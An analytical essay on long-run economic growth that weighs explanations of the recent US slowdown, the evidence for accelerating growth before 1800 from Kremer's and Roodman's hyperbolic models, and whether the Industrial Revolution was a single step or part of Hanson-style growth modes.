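The largest item is the change in the share of the population at work. This share rose as the baby-boom generation entered the workforce and had fewer children than its parents, which added 0.45 percentage points to annual growth in 1950–2000. It fell as that generation began to retire, which subtracted 0.35 points in 2000–2016, a difference of 0.80 points between the two periods. In LSE's *Slow economic growth is a sign of success* (2020), Vollrath describes the baby boom as a one-time wave, and estimates that the boom and the rise in schooling had raised the growth rate by about 1.25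 points by 1990, compared with the years just after the Second World War.

He attributes most of the slowdown to success, because people had smaller families as they grew richer and as women gained access to contraception and paid work. One estimate in Clancy's *The slowdown we wanted* attributes about 1.05 points of the 1.25-point slowdown to choices that made people better off. An article in the Australian magazine Inside Story objects that the share of Americans aged 15 to 64 in the workforce fell by more than four percentage points between 2000 and 2020. Retirement at the usual age doesn't explain that fall, and many of those who left had probably lost good jobs.

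The breakdown is only approximate. In Vollrath's growth accounting, productivity growth fell by 0.25 points, yet he attributes 0.45 points of the slowdown to services and reduced movement, which should mainly affect productivity. The table also omits slower growth in schooling, which took away another 0.4 points.

Vollrath compares the years before and after 2000, so his period of fast growth includes the weak productivity growth of 1973–95. In those years, changes in the workforce raised income per person and helped offset the slowdown. Ageing and smaller families can't explain why growth in output per hour slowed in the 1970s, although the arrival of many young, inexperienced workers may have slowed it a little.

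Demography and schooling play a large part in Gordon's forecast. He first listed them among six "headwinds" in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012). Americans averaged 7.6 years of education in 1915, 12.5 in 1980 and 14.0 in 2016, so the rise has slowed and must end at some point. In the 2014 paper, Gordon subtracts 0.3 points a year from future growth for demography and 0.2 for education, lowering growth in output per person from its historical 2.0% to 1.5%. Weaker innovation since 1972 lowers his forecast further, to 0.9%. He deducts another 0.5 points for rising inequality and 0.2 for repaying government debt, but these affect how much income most people keep rather than how much the country produces.

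### The shift to services

Growth can slow even when technology improves at the same pace in every industry. The economists William Baumol and William Bowen described the reason, now called Baumol's cost disease, in a 1966 study of the performing arts. A string quartet needs as many players and as much time to perform a piece as it did two centuries ago, but the players' pay has to rise with pay elsewhere or they will take other jobs. Performances therefore keep getting more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

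Suppose an economy has 100 workers, half making goods and half providing services. Output per worker grows by 3% a year in goods and not at all in services. Everyone earns the same wage, and people always want goods and services in equal quantities. After about 23 years, each goods worker produces twice as much, so workers have moved into services, leaving 33 making goods and 67 providing services. A unit of services now costs twice as much as a unit of goods, so services take up two thirds of all spending.

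| Years from start | Output per goods worker | Price of services relative to goods | Share of spending on services | Growth of the whole economy, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 23 | 2 | 2 | 67% | 1.0 |
| 47 | 4 | 4 | 80% | 0.6 |
| 70 | 8 | 8 | 89% | 0.3 |

Growth in the whole economy is the average of growth in the two sectors, weighted by spending. At first, half of spending goes on goods, so growth is half of 3%, or 1.5%. After 70 years, only 11% does, so growth is 0.3%, although neither sector has slowed. Everyone still gets richer and can buy more of both. The slowdown depends on people continuing to buy services as they become more expensive. If they bought fewer, so that half of spending always went on goods, growth would stay at 1.5%.

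Real economies have moved in this direction, but slowly. Byrne and colleagues recalculated American TFP growth as if every industry had kept its 1987 share of the economy, and found almost the same slowdown. Between 1987 and 2013 the share of services and other poorly measured industries rose by only ten percentage points, and part of that shift was towards the faster-growing industries in this group. Vollrath's estimate of 0.2 points is larger, partly because he compares longer periods, but it too leaves most of the slowdown unexplained. About two thirds of industries slowed after 2004, which a shift between industries can't explain. Manhattan Institute's *‘Fully Grown’ Review* finds Vollrath's book less convincing on why productivity grows so slowly in so many industries.

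### Competition and investment

Productive firms normally take workers and customers from less productive ones, and this raises average productivity even if no firm improves. In America fewer firms now open and close, and people change jobs and move house less often. Vollrath attributes 0.25 points of the slowdown to these changes. Weaker competition may be one cause, since a firm with few rivals can survive without improving. But Clancy's *Maybe There is No Technological Slowdown* lists several others, including the fall in births decades earlier and high house prices that keep workers out of the most productive cities. So if Vollrath's method is right, weaker competition probably accounts for less than 0.25 points of the slowdown.

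Powerful firms could also waste some of the gains from new technology. *Why Is Productivity Growth Slow?* (Syverson, 2018) includes this among four possible explanations. In this account, a few firms capture the benefits, and others spend heavily trying to take them or protect their own. The high profits reported in Syverson's earlier paper fit this explanation, but they don't show how much growth was lost.

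Low investment had a larger effect on output per hour. After 2004, growth in output per hour fell by about 1.75 percentage points and TFP growth by about 1.25. Slower growth in equipment per worker and in skills accounts for the remaining half point or so. Byrne and colleagues considered the weak investment after 2010 partly temporary. But firms also invest less when there is less new technology worth buying, so low investment may be a result of the slowdown as well as a cause.

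### Which causes could reverse?

Gordon's explanation implies that growth won't return to its 1920–70 rate unless new inventions change as much of daily life as the earlier ones did. Education is also unlikely to provide a second boost of the same size, since the shift to most people finishing school can happen only once.

Ageing reduces growth in income per person only while the share of people at work is falling. Gordon estimates that the baby-boom generation will finish retiring in about 2034, but Vollrath expects demography to slow growth for several more decades, according to strategy+business' *The upside of slow growth*. More immigration could offset some of this effect. When the share of people at work stops falling, income per person will again grow about as fast as output per hour. Its growth won't return to the earlier average of 2.25% unless productivity growth also rises, because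 that average included the effect of a long rise in employment.

Cost disease is more persistent, and faster progress in making goods can make it worse by moving more spending into services. Only higher productivity in services would cure it. That is possible, since TFP grew faster after 2007 in the poorly measured services than in the well-measured industries, according to Byrne and colleagues. Governments could address weak competition and expensive housing, but the estimates above suggest that this would recover a few tenths of a point at most.

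The best case for a revival in growth is that the gains from a technology can be delayed. Electricity and the internal combustion engine raised productivity in several waves, as Syverson notes, so the boom of 1995–2004 need not have been the only one that computers produce. A forecast based on productivity growth in 1974–94 would have missed that boom, and a forecast based on the boom would have been far too high for the decade after it. Ten or even twenty years of productivity data are therefore a poor guide to whether growth will recover.

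## Was growth already accelerating before 1800?

What steady growth under industrial capitalism implies for forecasts depends on how the economy grew before it. If the growth rate had been rising with the size of the world economy for thousands of years, steady growth in the richest countries since about 1870 is an exception to a much older pattern, and forecasters have some reason to expect growth to accelerate again. If growth was slow and uneven until a few centuries ago and then rose, there may be no trend to resume. AI could still cause fast growth, but ancient history would give no reason to expect it.

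The evidence from before 1800 is mostly about population. Most people lived barely above subsistence, so the world economy grew at nearly the same rate as the population. To know whether growth was accelerating in Roman or medieval times, we need estimates of how many people were alive, and much of the disagreement is about those estimates.

### More people, more ideas

The best-known argument for a long acceleration, made in Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), combines two older ideas. One, from Thomas Malthus, is that technology limits how many people the land can feed. The other, from the economists Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon, is that more people produce more inventions. An invention takes the same effort to make however many people use it. Once one farmer has worked out a better plough, all the others can copy it. So if everyone has the same chance of inventing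 something, a population twice as large makes twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

In the model, output depends on technology A and population p, while the amount of land stays fixed:

Y = A·p^α, with α between 0 and 1

Because α is below 1, each extra worker on the same land adds less output than the one before, so output per person falls as population rises. Population grows when income is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below, so it settles where income equals subsistence. Solving for p at that point shows that population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. If α is two thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people.

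Each person adds the same amount, r, to the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = r·p

Combining the two results gives

growth rate of p = r·p/(1−α)

This is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1. When population doubles, its growth rate doubles too.

In this simple version, population adjusts at once, so income per person stays the same. Kremer also worked out a version in which population takes time to respond. Income per person then rises slowly as technology improves faster, and people begin to have fewer children once incomes are high. The theory can thus fit the demographic transition, the fall in death rates and then in birth rates as countries grow richer. It applies to the whole world, or to regions that have no contact with each other, but not to single countries, because ideas cross borders.

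### Does world population fit the theory?

Kremer collected estimates of world population from 1 million BCE to 1990 and compared growth in each of 37 periods with population at the start of the period. For every extra billion people, annual growth was about 0.52 percentage points faster, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the theory requires. For the 1800 population of about 900 million, the line predicts growth of 0.47% a year. Actual growth over the next fifty years averaged 0.58% a year.

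Leaving out the data before 200 BCE hardly changed the slope, and three other sets of population estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82. When Kremer estimated the exponent B instead of assuming it was 1, he got values from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on the end date and how much weight he gave to long periods.

In the basic regression, population explained 92% of the variation in growth. But population rose from 0.9 billion in 1800 to 5.3 billion in 1990, so those two centuries strongly influence the fitted line. The line would still slope upwards even if growth had been constant until 1800.

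Kremer therefore also compared averages over long periods. By his figures, population grew by less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, by 0.037% from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE, and by 0.073% from 1 CE to 1600. He added that random errors in the old figures should hide a trend, because when an estimate is too low, the growth that follows it looks too fast. The errors therefore pair small populations with fast growth, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. This is a good reply to concerns about random errors, but it doesn't deal with a large error in one important figure.

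### Regions that lost contact

Kremer's second test compares separate regions instead of using world totals. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between them. People in the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania then had almost no contact until about 1500. If larger populations invent more, the regions with more land, and so more people, should have advanced faster in technology.

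| Region | Land, million km² | Population in about 1500, millions | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84.0 | 407 | 4.85 |
| The Americas | 38.4 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |

The Old World had the most advanced technology in 1500. Next came the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and calendars, and then Australia, where people lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmania ranked fourth, as its people had no boomerangs or spear-throwers and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, which is nearby and much smaller, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to population, the chance of the four inhabited regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

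The comparison is good evidence that a large, connected population helps technology advance. But there are only five cases, and a large landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so the advantage may not come from the number of inventors. The model also fits the order of the five cases better than their population densities. Reproducing the Old World's density in 1500 requires setting inventiveness per person at about six times its value in the regression on world population. Even then, the model predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, far below the estimated 0.36. Kremer suggests that differences in land quality or a low estimate of the starting population could explain some of the gap.

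### Adding chance to the curve

Roodman applied a similar idea to GWP and allowed for luck. In simplified form, his model is

growth rate of y = s·y^B + δ + random shock

The first term is the scale effect, and the second, δ, is depreciation. In his main results δ is negative, because tools wear out and people forget skills. Depreciation and bad luck can outweigh the scale effect for a very long time in a tiny economy, but the scale effect dominates in a large one.

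The shocks have lasting effects. If an epidemic delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, it also delays everything that depends on the wheel. Kremer's regression adds a separate error to each period and does not account for how a shock in one decade changes growth in the next. Roodman used a branch of mathematics common in finance, in which small random shocks arrive continuously and build on one another. This let him estimate a range of possible histories as well as a single curve.

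Roodman's paper is dated June 2020, although he posted it on arXiv only in May 2026, and its data end in 2019. In his preferred version, which starts in 10,000 BCE, B is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. According to Coefficient Giving, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The range is much wider for simulations that start in 10,000 BCE. Output becomes infinite by 1527 in half of them, but in a plotted sample of twenty, it does so by 3000 BCE in one and still has not by 5000 CE in others.

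Roodman repeated the exercise with other periods and data.

| Data | B | Median year of infinite output or population |
|---|---|---|
| GWP from 10,000 BCE (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with older figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| The same, with older figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE | 0.63 | 2041 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, with yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
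| GWP from 10,000 BCE, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| DeLong's GWP series, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| World population from 10,000 BCE | about 0.5 | 2175 |

Most of these versions use one figure per decade after 1950. With yearly figures, B in the preferred version falls to 0.43. Roodman suspects that yearly fluctuations hide some of the long-run effect. The model works badly for income per person, both for the world and for France, which he used to represent the frontier. Half of those simulations reach infinity before 6600 BCE.

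B stays well above zero in every version, but the standard error of 0.05 doesn't cover every possible error, because it assumes that one equation, with the same B, has applied since 10,000 BCE. The test with raised figures also suggests that the estimate doesn't depend much on ancient growth. Roodman roughly doubled GWP in 1 CE but raised GWP in 1700 by only 28%, which removed a large part of the growth between those dates, and B still went up. The estimate seems to come mainly from the contrast between slow growth before the modern era and fast growth during it.

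### Where do the ancient figures come from?

The strongest criticism of this work is about its data. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, an informal study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, looked for the source of Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE. As far as he could tell, they all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

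Kremer took his figures for this period from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). They used Roman and Chinese censuses where they could, but for dates before about 200 BCE they had only archaeological and anthropological evidence. Coefficient Giving quotes their joking admission that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

Other researchers then reused the same figures, so any agreement among their studies about ancient growth largely reflects one source, McEvedy and Jones's atlas. Maddison relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for all his estimates before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). DeLong (1998) used Kremer's population series to estimate world output. Hanson (2000), who describes history as a series of separate exponential growth modes, started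 from DeLong's output series. Roodman also used McEvedy and Jones.

Measuring growth by output instead of population adds little independent evidence. In Roodman's data, income per person rises only from $400 a year in 10,000 BCE to $566 in 1500, while population grows about a hundredfold. He had no income figures for most dates in between, so he assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows world income per person falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that income in Europe rose after the Black Death.

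DeLong instead estimated ancient incomes from population growth. He found that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, income per person was higher when population grew faster, and he applied this relationship to much earlier periods. AI Impacts finds that growth in his series rises roughly in line with the size of the economy. This is weak support for the theory, because DeLong derived ancient incomes from the same population growth that the theory tries to explain. His method gives a large rise in income per person between 1 and 1000 CE and a small one between 1000 and 1500, whereas Maddison later estimated a slight fall followed by a rise of a quarter.

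### How much depends on the year 1?

Any comparison of growth before and after 1 CE depends on the population estimate for that year. If the estimate is too low, growth looks too slow before 1 CE and too fast afterwards. The table keeps McEvedy and Jones's figures of 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and 425 million in 1500, and changes only the figure for 1 CE. The published estimates all appear in Kremer's paper.

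| Population in 1 CE, millions | Growth from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE, % a year | Growth from 1 CE to 1500, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 133 (Deevey) | 0.035 | 0.077 |
| 170 (McEvedy and Jones) | 0.037 | 0.061 |
| 231 (equal growth) | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| 256 (Clark, for 14 CE) | 0.042 | 0.034 |
| 300 (middle of Durand's range) | 0.043 | 0.023 |

With McEvedy and Jones's population figure for 1 CE, the growth rate rises by about two thirds after that date. If the population in 1 CE was 231 million, 36% above their figure, the growth rate doesn't change. With Clark's or Durand's figure, growth slows down. Durand's higher figure for 1500 would raise growth after 1 CE to 0.035%, still lower than before 1 CE. A population database built for climate research gives an uncertainty of 75% either way for 1 CE, so an error of 36% would not be surprising.

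Roodman notes that published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than about 30%. This is only slightly reassuring, because he also says the estimates are not independent, and those in the table differ by much more.

McEvedy and Jones's own figures imply that population growth slowed from 0.14% a year between 1000 and 200 BCE to 0.05% a year between 200 BCE and 1000 CE, even though the population was larger in the later period. Kremer found some signs of a break in the relationship between population size and growth at around 200 BCE. He suggested that the settlement of new land had added to earlier growth, but this is also when the figures start to come from censuses.

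Garfinkel tested the earlier period by fitting the hyperbolic equation to population figures that stop in 1700. His confidence interval for B ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean exponential growth, as well as values that would mean strong acceleration. Even if the data up to 1700 are accurate, they are too few and too uneven to distinguish exponential from accelerating growth.

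### What archaeologists have found

Garfinkel also looked at radiocarbon evidence, which doesn't come from the atlas. Archaeologists date organic remains and use the number of finds from each period as a rough guide to how many people lived in a region. Many of the resulting population series show a burst of fast growth in one millennium, with slower growth before and after. The researchers usually attribute the burst to the start of intensive farming there.

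Smooth hyperbolic growth would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Garfinkel concluded that the best-grounded data are "at least weakly in tension" with hyperbolic growth, but he thought there was about a one in three chance that radiocarbon data are almost useless for this question. People who settle down and farm may leave different kinds of remains, so the number of finds could rise faster than the population. It is also unclear whether researchers define "intensive farming" independently of growth or apply the term to whichever period shows a jump in growth.

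Garfinkel had also considered genetic data, but these were even less helpful. Geneticists estimate effective population size, which depends on the genetic diversity that survives. If one tribe with better farming wipes out another, the total population may grow quickly while effective population size falls. When a commenter explained this, Garfinkel agreed that the data probably can't show how total population changed.

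### Did inventions drive early growth?

Garfinkel doubts the theory as well as the data. In his reading of Chinese history from 200 to 1800, much of the growth came from early-ripening rice, American crops, turning marshes into rice fields, and wider markets, while new machines and methods mattered less. Some of these changes count as technology in Kremer's broad sense, which covers anything that raises output from the same people and land. But if a region grows by clearing land or getting a crop from another continent, its growth need not depend on how many inventors it has.

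Garfinkel reports that the theory may also stop predicting hyperbolic growth when more recent data determine one of its parameters. The parameter for how hard inventions become shows how this can happen. Kremer's simple model assumes that inventing gets no harder as technology advances. In his more general version, the growth rate of population is proportional to

p^(1 − (1−α)(1−φ))

where φ is 1 in the simple model and lower if each advance makes the next one harder. The exponent on p takes the place of B. If α is two thirds and φ is zero, the exponent is also two thirds, and growth is still hyperbolic. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied American research since 1930, and their results imply a φ of about −2.1, as Roodman reports. Then the exponent is almost exactly zero, and a larger population no longer grows any faster.

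This result depends on land's share of income. If that share is a tenth instead of a third, the exponent is 0.69 and growth accelerates again. It's also doubtful that an estimate from American research since 1930 applies well to Bronze Age farming. The theory gives a plausible reason to expect acceleration but doesn't guarantee it.

### How defenders of the trend replied

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had commented on a draft of Garfinkel's post, agreed in a reply that the estimate for 1 CE could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5 or more. He also agreed that without that estimate, we know very little about whether growth accelerated between 10,000 BCE and 1500.

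Christiano preferred to compare growth between dates that are far apart. If the economy grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have made it about 13,000 times larger, which nobody believes, so growth must have sped up at some point. But as Christiano noted, some of that fivefold increase came after 1500. If the economy only doubled between 1 CE and 1500, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years gives about a hundredfold increase, which is much more believable. The answer therefore again depends on the figure for 1 CE.

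Christiano still thought that continuous acceleration was the better starting assumption. He argued that changes between 10,000 BCE and 1500 make up only about a sixth of the evidence, and that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better. A model with three constant growth rates and two sudden jumps has more parameters than a hyperbola, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He also doubted that the bursts in the radiocarbon data were meaningful, because a process with steady acceleration and a lot of randomness would often produce similar ones.

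Garfinkel replied that rising growth after 1500 doesn't favour either side. If the world moved from slow to fast growth over a few centuries, growth would also rise during the change. The period was also unusual because potatoes and maize from the Americas let farmers in Europe and Asia feed many more people. He finds a long, noisy acceleration about as plausible as a single transition. He seems right about the data, so the choice between them depends mostly on prior assumptions about history.

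Garfinkel often treated the theory as a claim that B equals 1, meaning that the growth rate rises in proportion to size. Roodman replied that the more important question is whether B is above zero, because any positive value implies that size becomes infinite at a finite date. Evidence that B is not 1 therefore doesn't count against Roodman's own estimate of 0.55. Garfinkel agreed and accepted that his study had sometimes confused the two claims.

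The size of B still matters for forecasts. If growth starts at 2% a year, output becomes infinite after about 91 years with Roodman's B, but after 500 years if B is 0.1. Predicting explosive growth this century therefore requires a B well above zero. Garfinkel's estimate from the data up to 1700 is consistent with values as high as 0.5, so it neither rules out nor supports a B that large.

Roodman also objected to the claim that Kremer's regressions show only that growth has increased. Any curve can fit history if every departure from it counts as an error, so a fair test is whether the errors look random, and Kremer had checked this. But Roodman's own model has trouble with the same test. When he fitted it to data up to 1700, it gave only about a 5% chance of a GWP as high as the actual figure for 1820. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also high relative to the model's predictions, and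 those since 1960 have been low. Roodman accepted that growth may accelerate in separate episodes, and that all of them may already be over.

### How far back does the acceleration go?

The population growth rate must have risen at some point between the age of foragers and the age of farmers. At the 0.037% a year that Kremer gives for the period after 10,000 BCE, population doubles about every 1,900 years. If it had grown that fast for the previous 190,000 years, it would have doubled about a hundred times, and the 4 million people of 10,000 BCE would have come from far less than one person. Even very large errors in the estimates can't change this conclusion, though we can't tell from it whether the rise was sudden or gradual.

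The acceleration after 1500 is also well supported. By McEvedy and Jones's estimates, population grew by 0.06% a year between 1 CE and 1500 and by 0.25% a year between 1500 and 1800. Constant growth from 1 CE to 1800 would require a population of about 680 million in 1500, which is 60% more than they estimate, but the climate database implies an uncertainty of about 30% for that date. If the population in 1 CE was higher than they thought, the increase in growth after 1500 was even greater.

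Growth was already accelerating before 1800, when industrial capitalism had barely begun to spread from Britain. The rise was uneven. Population hardly grew between 1600 and 1650, during the Thirty Years' War and the fall of China's Ming dynasty, but it was growing by 0.45% a year by the second half of the eighteenth century.

Nobody has shown that growth rose steadily with the size of the economy between the start of farming and 1500. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the historical data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth, but the data from this period are too ambiguous to support a forecast. Plausible changes to a single population estimate can make growth appear to speed up, stay constant or slow down.

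This weakens the case for extrapolating Roodman's curve. Two increases in the growth rate, one after the start of farming and one after 1500, would produce a positive B even if the rate had been flat in between. His estimate of 0.55 summarises how much growth has risen over twelve thousand years, but the data do not show that each doubling of the economy raised the growth rate by a similar proportion.

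## Was the Industrial Revolution a single step or part of a longer acceleration?

Everyone in this debate accepts that the growth rate rose during the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, but they disagree about what kind of rise it was. It may have been a single step from a low rate to a higher one, in which case the rate should be roughly steady before and after the step, and there is no particular reason to expect another. It may instead have been one of several steps, like the much earlier change from foraging to farming, with long periods of steady growth between them. Or the growth rate may rise continuously as the economy gets larger, and the nineteenth century was just when the rise became easy to see. In that case the rate should have kept rising after 1900.

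### How sudden was the change in Britain?

Britain industrialised first, so its growth rates are the most direct evidence. In the 1960s the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output grew by about 2% a year from 1780 to 1800 and 3% from 1800 to 1830, which looked like a sudden take-off. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley later lowered these figures, arguing that earlier estimates gave too much weight to cotton, which grew very fast but started small. On their figures, output grew by about 0.7% a year until 1780, 1.4% from 1780 to 1801 and 1.9% from 1801 to 1831. Most of the increase came from population growth. Income per person was still growing by only about 0.5% a year in the early nineteenth century.

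Growth in Britain's total output then levelled off. Maddison estimates it at about 2.0% a year in 1820–70 and 1.9% in 1870–1913. The growth rate therefore rose for about half a century and then stopped rising, as we'd expect from a single step but not from hyperbolic growth.

The gradual rise in growth before 1830 is weaker evidence for a continuous curve than it seems, because a sudden change in a few industries also raises total growth gradually. Suppose new industries make up 2% of output and grow by 8% a year, while the rest of the economy grows by 0.5%. Total growth is then 0.65%. After about 35 years, the new industries make up 20% of output and total growth is 2%, although neither part of the economy has sped up. The historian Anton Howes made a similar point in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel's study of early growth, where he argued that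 an astonishing improvement in manufacturing in 1300 might hardly have affected total output because most of the economy was farming.

The size of the economy also explains too little of the rise in growth. British output grew about two and a half times between the midpoints of 1700–60 and 1801–31. With Roodman's scale effect of 0.55, that would raise growth from 0.7% to about 1.2% a year, well short of the 1.9% that Crafts and Harley found. The theory is about the whole connected world, but the world economy was growing more slowly than Britain's, so using world output would make the gap larger.

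### Removing a barrier

Garfinkel calls the one-time move a "phase transition". In this account, a slow-growing economy became a fast-growing one fairly quickly because some barrier fell, the economy passed a tipping point, or a new feedback loop began. He leans towards this account partly because most of the prominent economic historians he had read favour it, though they disagree about what the barrier was. He admits that it is vaguer and less elegant than a single law of growth.

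The power of rulers is one possible factor, since a merchant who expects the king to seize his profits has little reason to invest. In *The Rise of Europe*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2002) trace western Europe's growth after 1500 largely to the countries that traded across the Atlantic. The gains were greatest where institutions already limited the monarchy, especially its control of overseas trade. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that trade made merchants in these countries powerful enough to restrain the monarchy further and win better protection for property.

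Joel Mokyr, who received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, gives more weight to knowledge. He distinguishes between knowing how to make something work and knowing why it works (Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings). A craftsman with only a recipe can improve it by trial and error, but he soon runs out of things to try. If he knows why it works, he has a better idea of what to try next. Mokyr's second condition is a society open to new ideas (Nobel Prize, *Joel Mokyr*, 2025). Established groups often resist inventions that threaten their privileges, according to the European Central Bank's account of his work.

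In *The Free-Market Innovation Machine* (2002), the economist William Baumol argued that large firms in market economies compete mainly through new products and methods. They can't rely on a lucky inventor coming along, so they pay for research every year and innovation becomes routine.

Robert Allen's explanation of the Industrial Revolution, as Garfinkel summarises it, begins with expanding trade, which caused a boom in English textile manufacturing that made labour expensive. England also had unusually cheap coal, so it was profitable to invent machines that burned coal and saved labour, as it might not have been anywhere before. Work in trade and manufacturing also spread literacy and numeracy. Eventually growth depended on invention instead of expanding trade, and other countries copied the machines.

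Causes like these can raise the growth rate a great deal, but they can't keep raising it. Suppose inventors could improve productivity by 2% a year without barriers, but insecure property, secrecy and hostility to new methods block nine tenths of the gains, so productivity grows by only 0.2% a year. If all these barriers fall within a century, growth rises tenfold, to 2%. It can't rise tenfold again this way, because the barriers are already gone and firms already pay for research every year. This would explain why growth since the Industrial Revolution has been, in the words of the Nobel Prize (2025) announcement, "sustained and remarkably stable", whereas earlier bursts of growth always ended. Other barriers may still be holding growth down, but this account gives no way to predict when they will fall.

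Geography supports this view. Britain produced a very large share of the key inventions, while China, which was similarly advanced and had about thirty times as many people, made hardly any technical progress in the same period. Garfinkel also notes that South Korea's growth rate may have been about ten times North Korea's for much of their history, so bad institutions can hold growth far below what population would allow. Defenders of the scale theory can answer that it doesn't predict which country will industrialise first, and that chance may have favoured Britain, but then the theory explains much less about the Industrial Revolution than it first seemed to.

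Christiano objected that Garfinkel's explanation had too many causes. Garfinkel had listed seven ways in which farming societies differed from modern ones, including their dependence on plants for energy, their lack of modern financial institutions and their contempt for commerce. If these seven things changed independently, they would change at different times, and growth would rise gradually. Garfinkel replied that one change can set off another, as in Allen's story, though he conceded that such explanations are "never all that satisfying".

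Roodman questioned whether institutions are a rival explanation, since laws and customs count as technology in Kremer's broad sense. More people may also mean more societies trying different arrangements and learning from one another. This argument is reasonable for the world as a whole, but it makes the scale theory harder to test, because almost any cause of growth could then count as a result of population.

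### Has the singularity already happened?

Forecasters often use the word "singularity" for a future period of technical change so fast that nobody can see beyond it. The statistician Cosma Shalizi thinks the singularity already happened, in the long nineteenth century, and was over by the end of 1918. He makes this argument in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a short blog post that he calls a "semi-crank pet notion". In his account, technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, people overcame ancient limits of distance and time, and human life became bound up with machines. He also argues that markets and bureaucracies were the kind of vast, inhuman systems for processing information that people now fear from computers.

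Shalizi's dates fit the leading economies quite well, since most of the rise in growth at the frontier came before 1914, but they fit the world as a whole less well, because GWP grew fastest in 1950–73. DeLong takes up Shalizi's claim but divides the change into two periods. In his account, the British Industrial Revolution of 1750–1870 opened up the possibilities, and the period from 1870 to 2010 set the patterns in which people are likely to live.

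Shalizi argues from how thoroughly life changed and gives no growth figures. His argument is a useful reminder that a society can be transformed while its output grows by only 2% or 3% a year. It is a weak argument against a second transformation, since people living through the first had no precedent for it either, except perhaps the start of farming.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson treats the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution as two events of the same kind. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes two million years of world output as the sum of a few exponential curves, or modes, each with its own doubling time. The growth rate of total output is the average of the modes' growth rates, weighted by their size, so a fast mode has almost no effect while it is small but largely determines the growth rate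 once it dominates. Growth is then steady until an even faster mode becomes large enough to matter.

Hanson fitted two versions. The first simply adds four exponentials. The second, which he prefers, uses three and combines an old mode x with a new mode y as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is ordinary addition. A higher value makes the switch between modes sharper, and a value near zero makes it very slow. Hanson estimates that a was 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming, which competed for the same land and labour, but only 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, which complemented each other.

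| Mode | Doubling time, four exponentials | Became the largest | Doubling time, preferred version | Became the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The unnamed mode has no obvious meaning, and Hanson thinks it appears only because adding the modes together makes the Industrial Revolution too abrupt. Both versions fit his data closely, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%. The best-fitting hyperbola had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004.

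To predict the next mode, Hanson assumed that it would speed growth up by about as much as earlier ones had. In his preferred version, the economy doubled roughly 150 to 240 times as fast in each mode as in the one before, so in the next it would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He estimated when that mode would begin from how much the economy had grown in each earlier mode before the next began. This gave a date of 1976 or 1996, though other ways of counting gave dates between 2067 and 2120. In a later version, Hanson wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

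The prediction of a doubling time in weeks is much less secure than its narrow range suggests. There have been only two transitions between economic modes in human history. Hanson added a third by treating the growth of animal brains over 550 million years as an earlier mode, although brain size isn't a measure of output. His four-exponential version fits almost as well, but its smallest past jump implies a next doubling time of four years, or growth of 19% a year, which wouldn't count as explosive. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Hutter (2012) gets a smaller jump with a different argument. If computers came to dominate the economy and output doubled as often as computing power, about every 1.5 years, growth would be ten times as fast as now.

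Hanson repeated the forecast in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, where he rounded the doubling times to 250,000, 900 and 15 years. He wrote that growth had sped up 250-fold and then 60-fold, and that a similar jump would make the economy double every week to a month. But jumps of that size from a 15-year doubling time would give a range of about three weeks to three months. His shorter range makes sense only if the industrial economy doubles about every six years, as in his preferred model.

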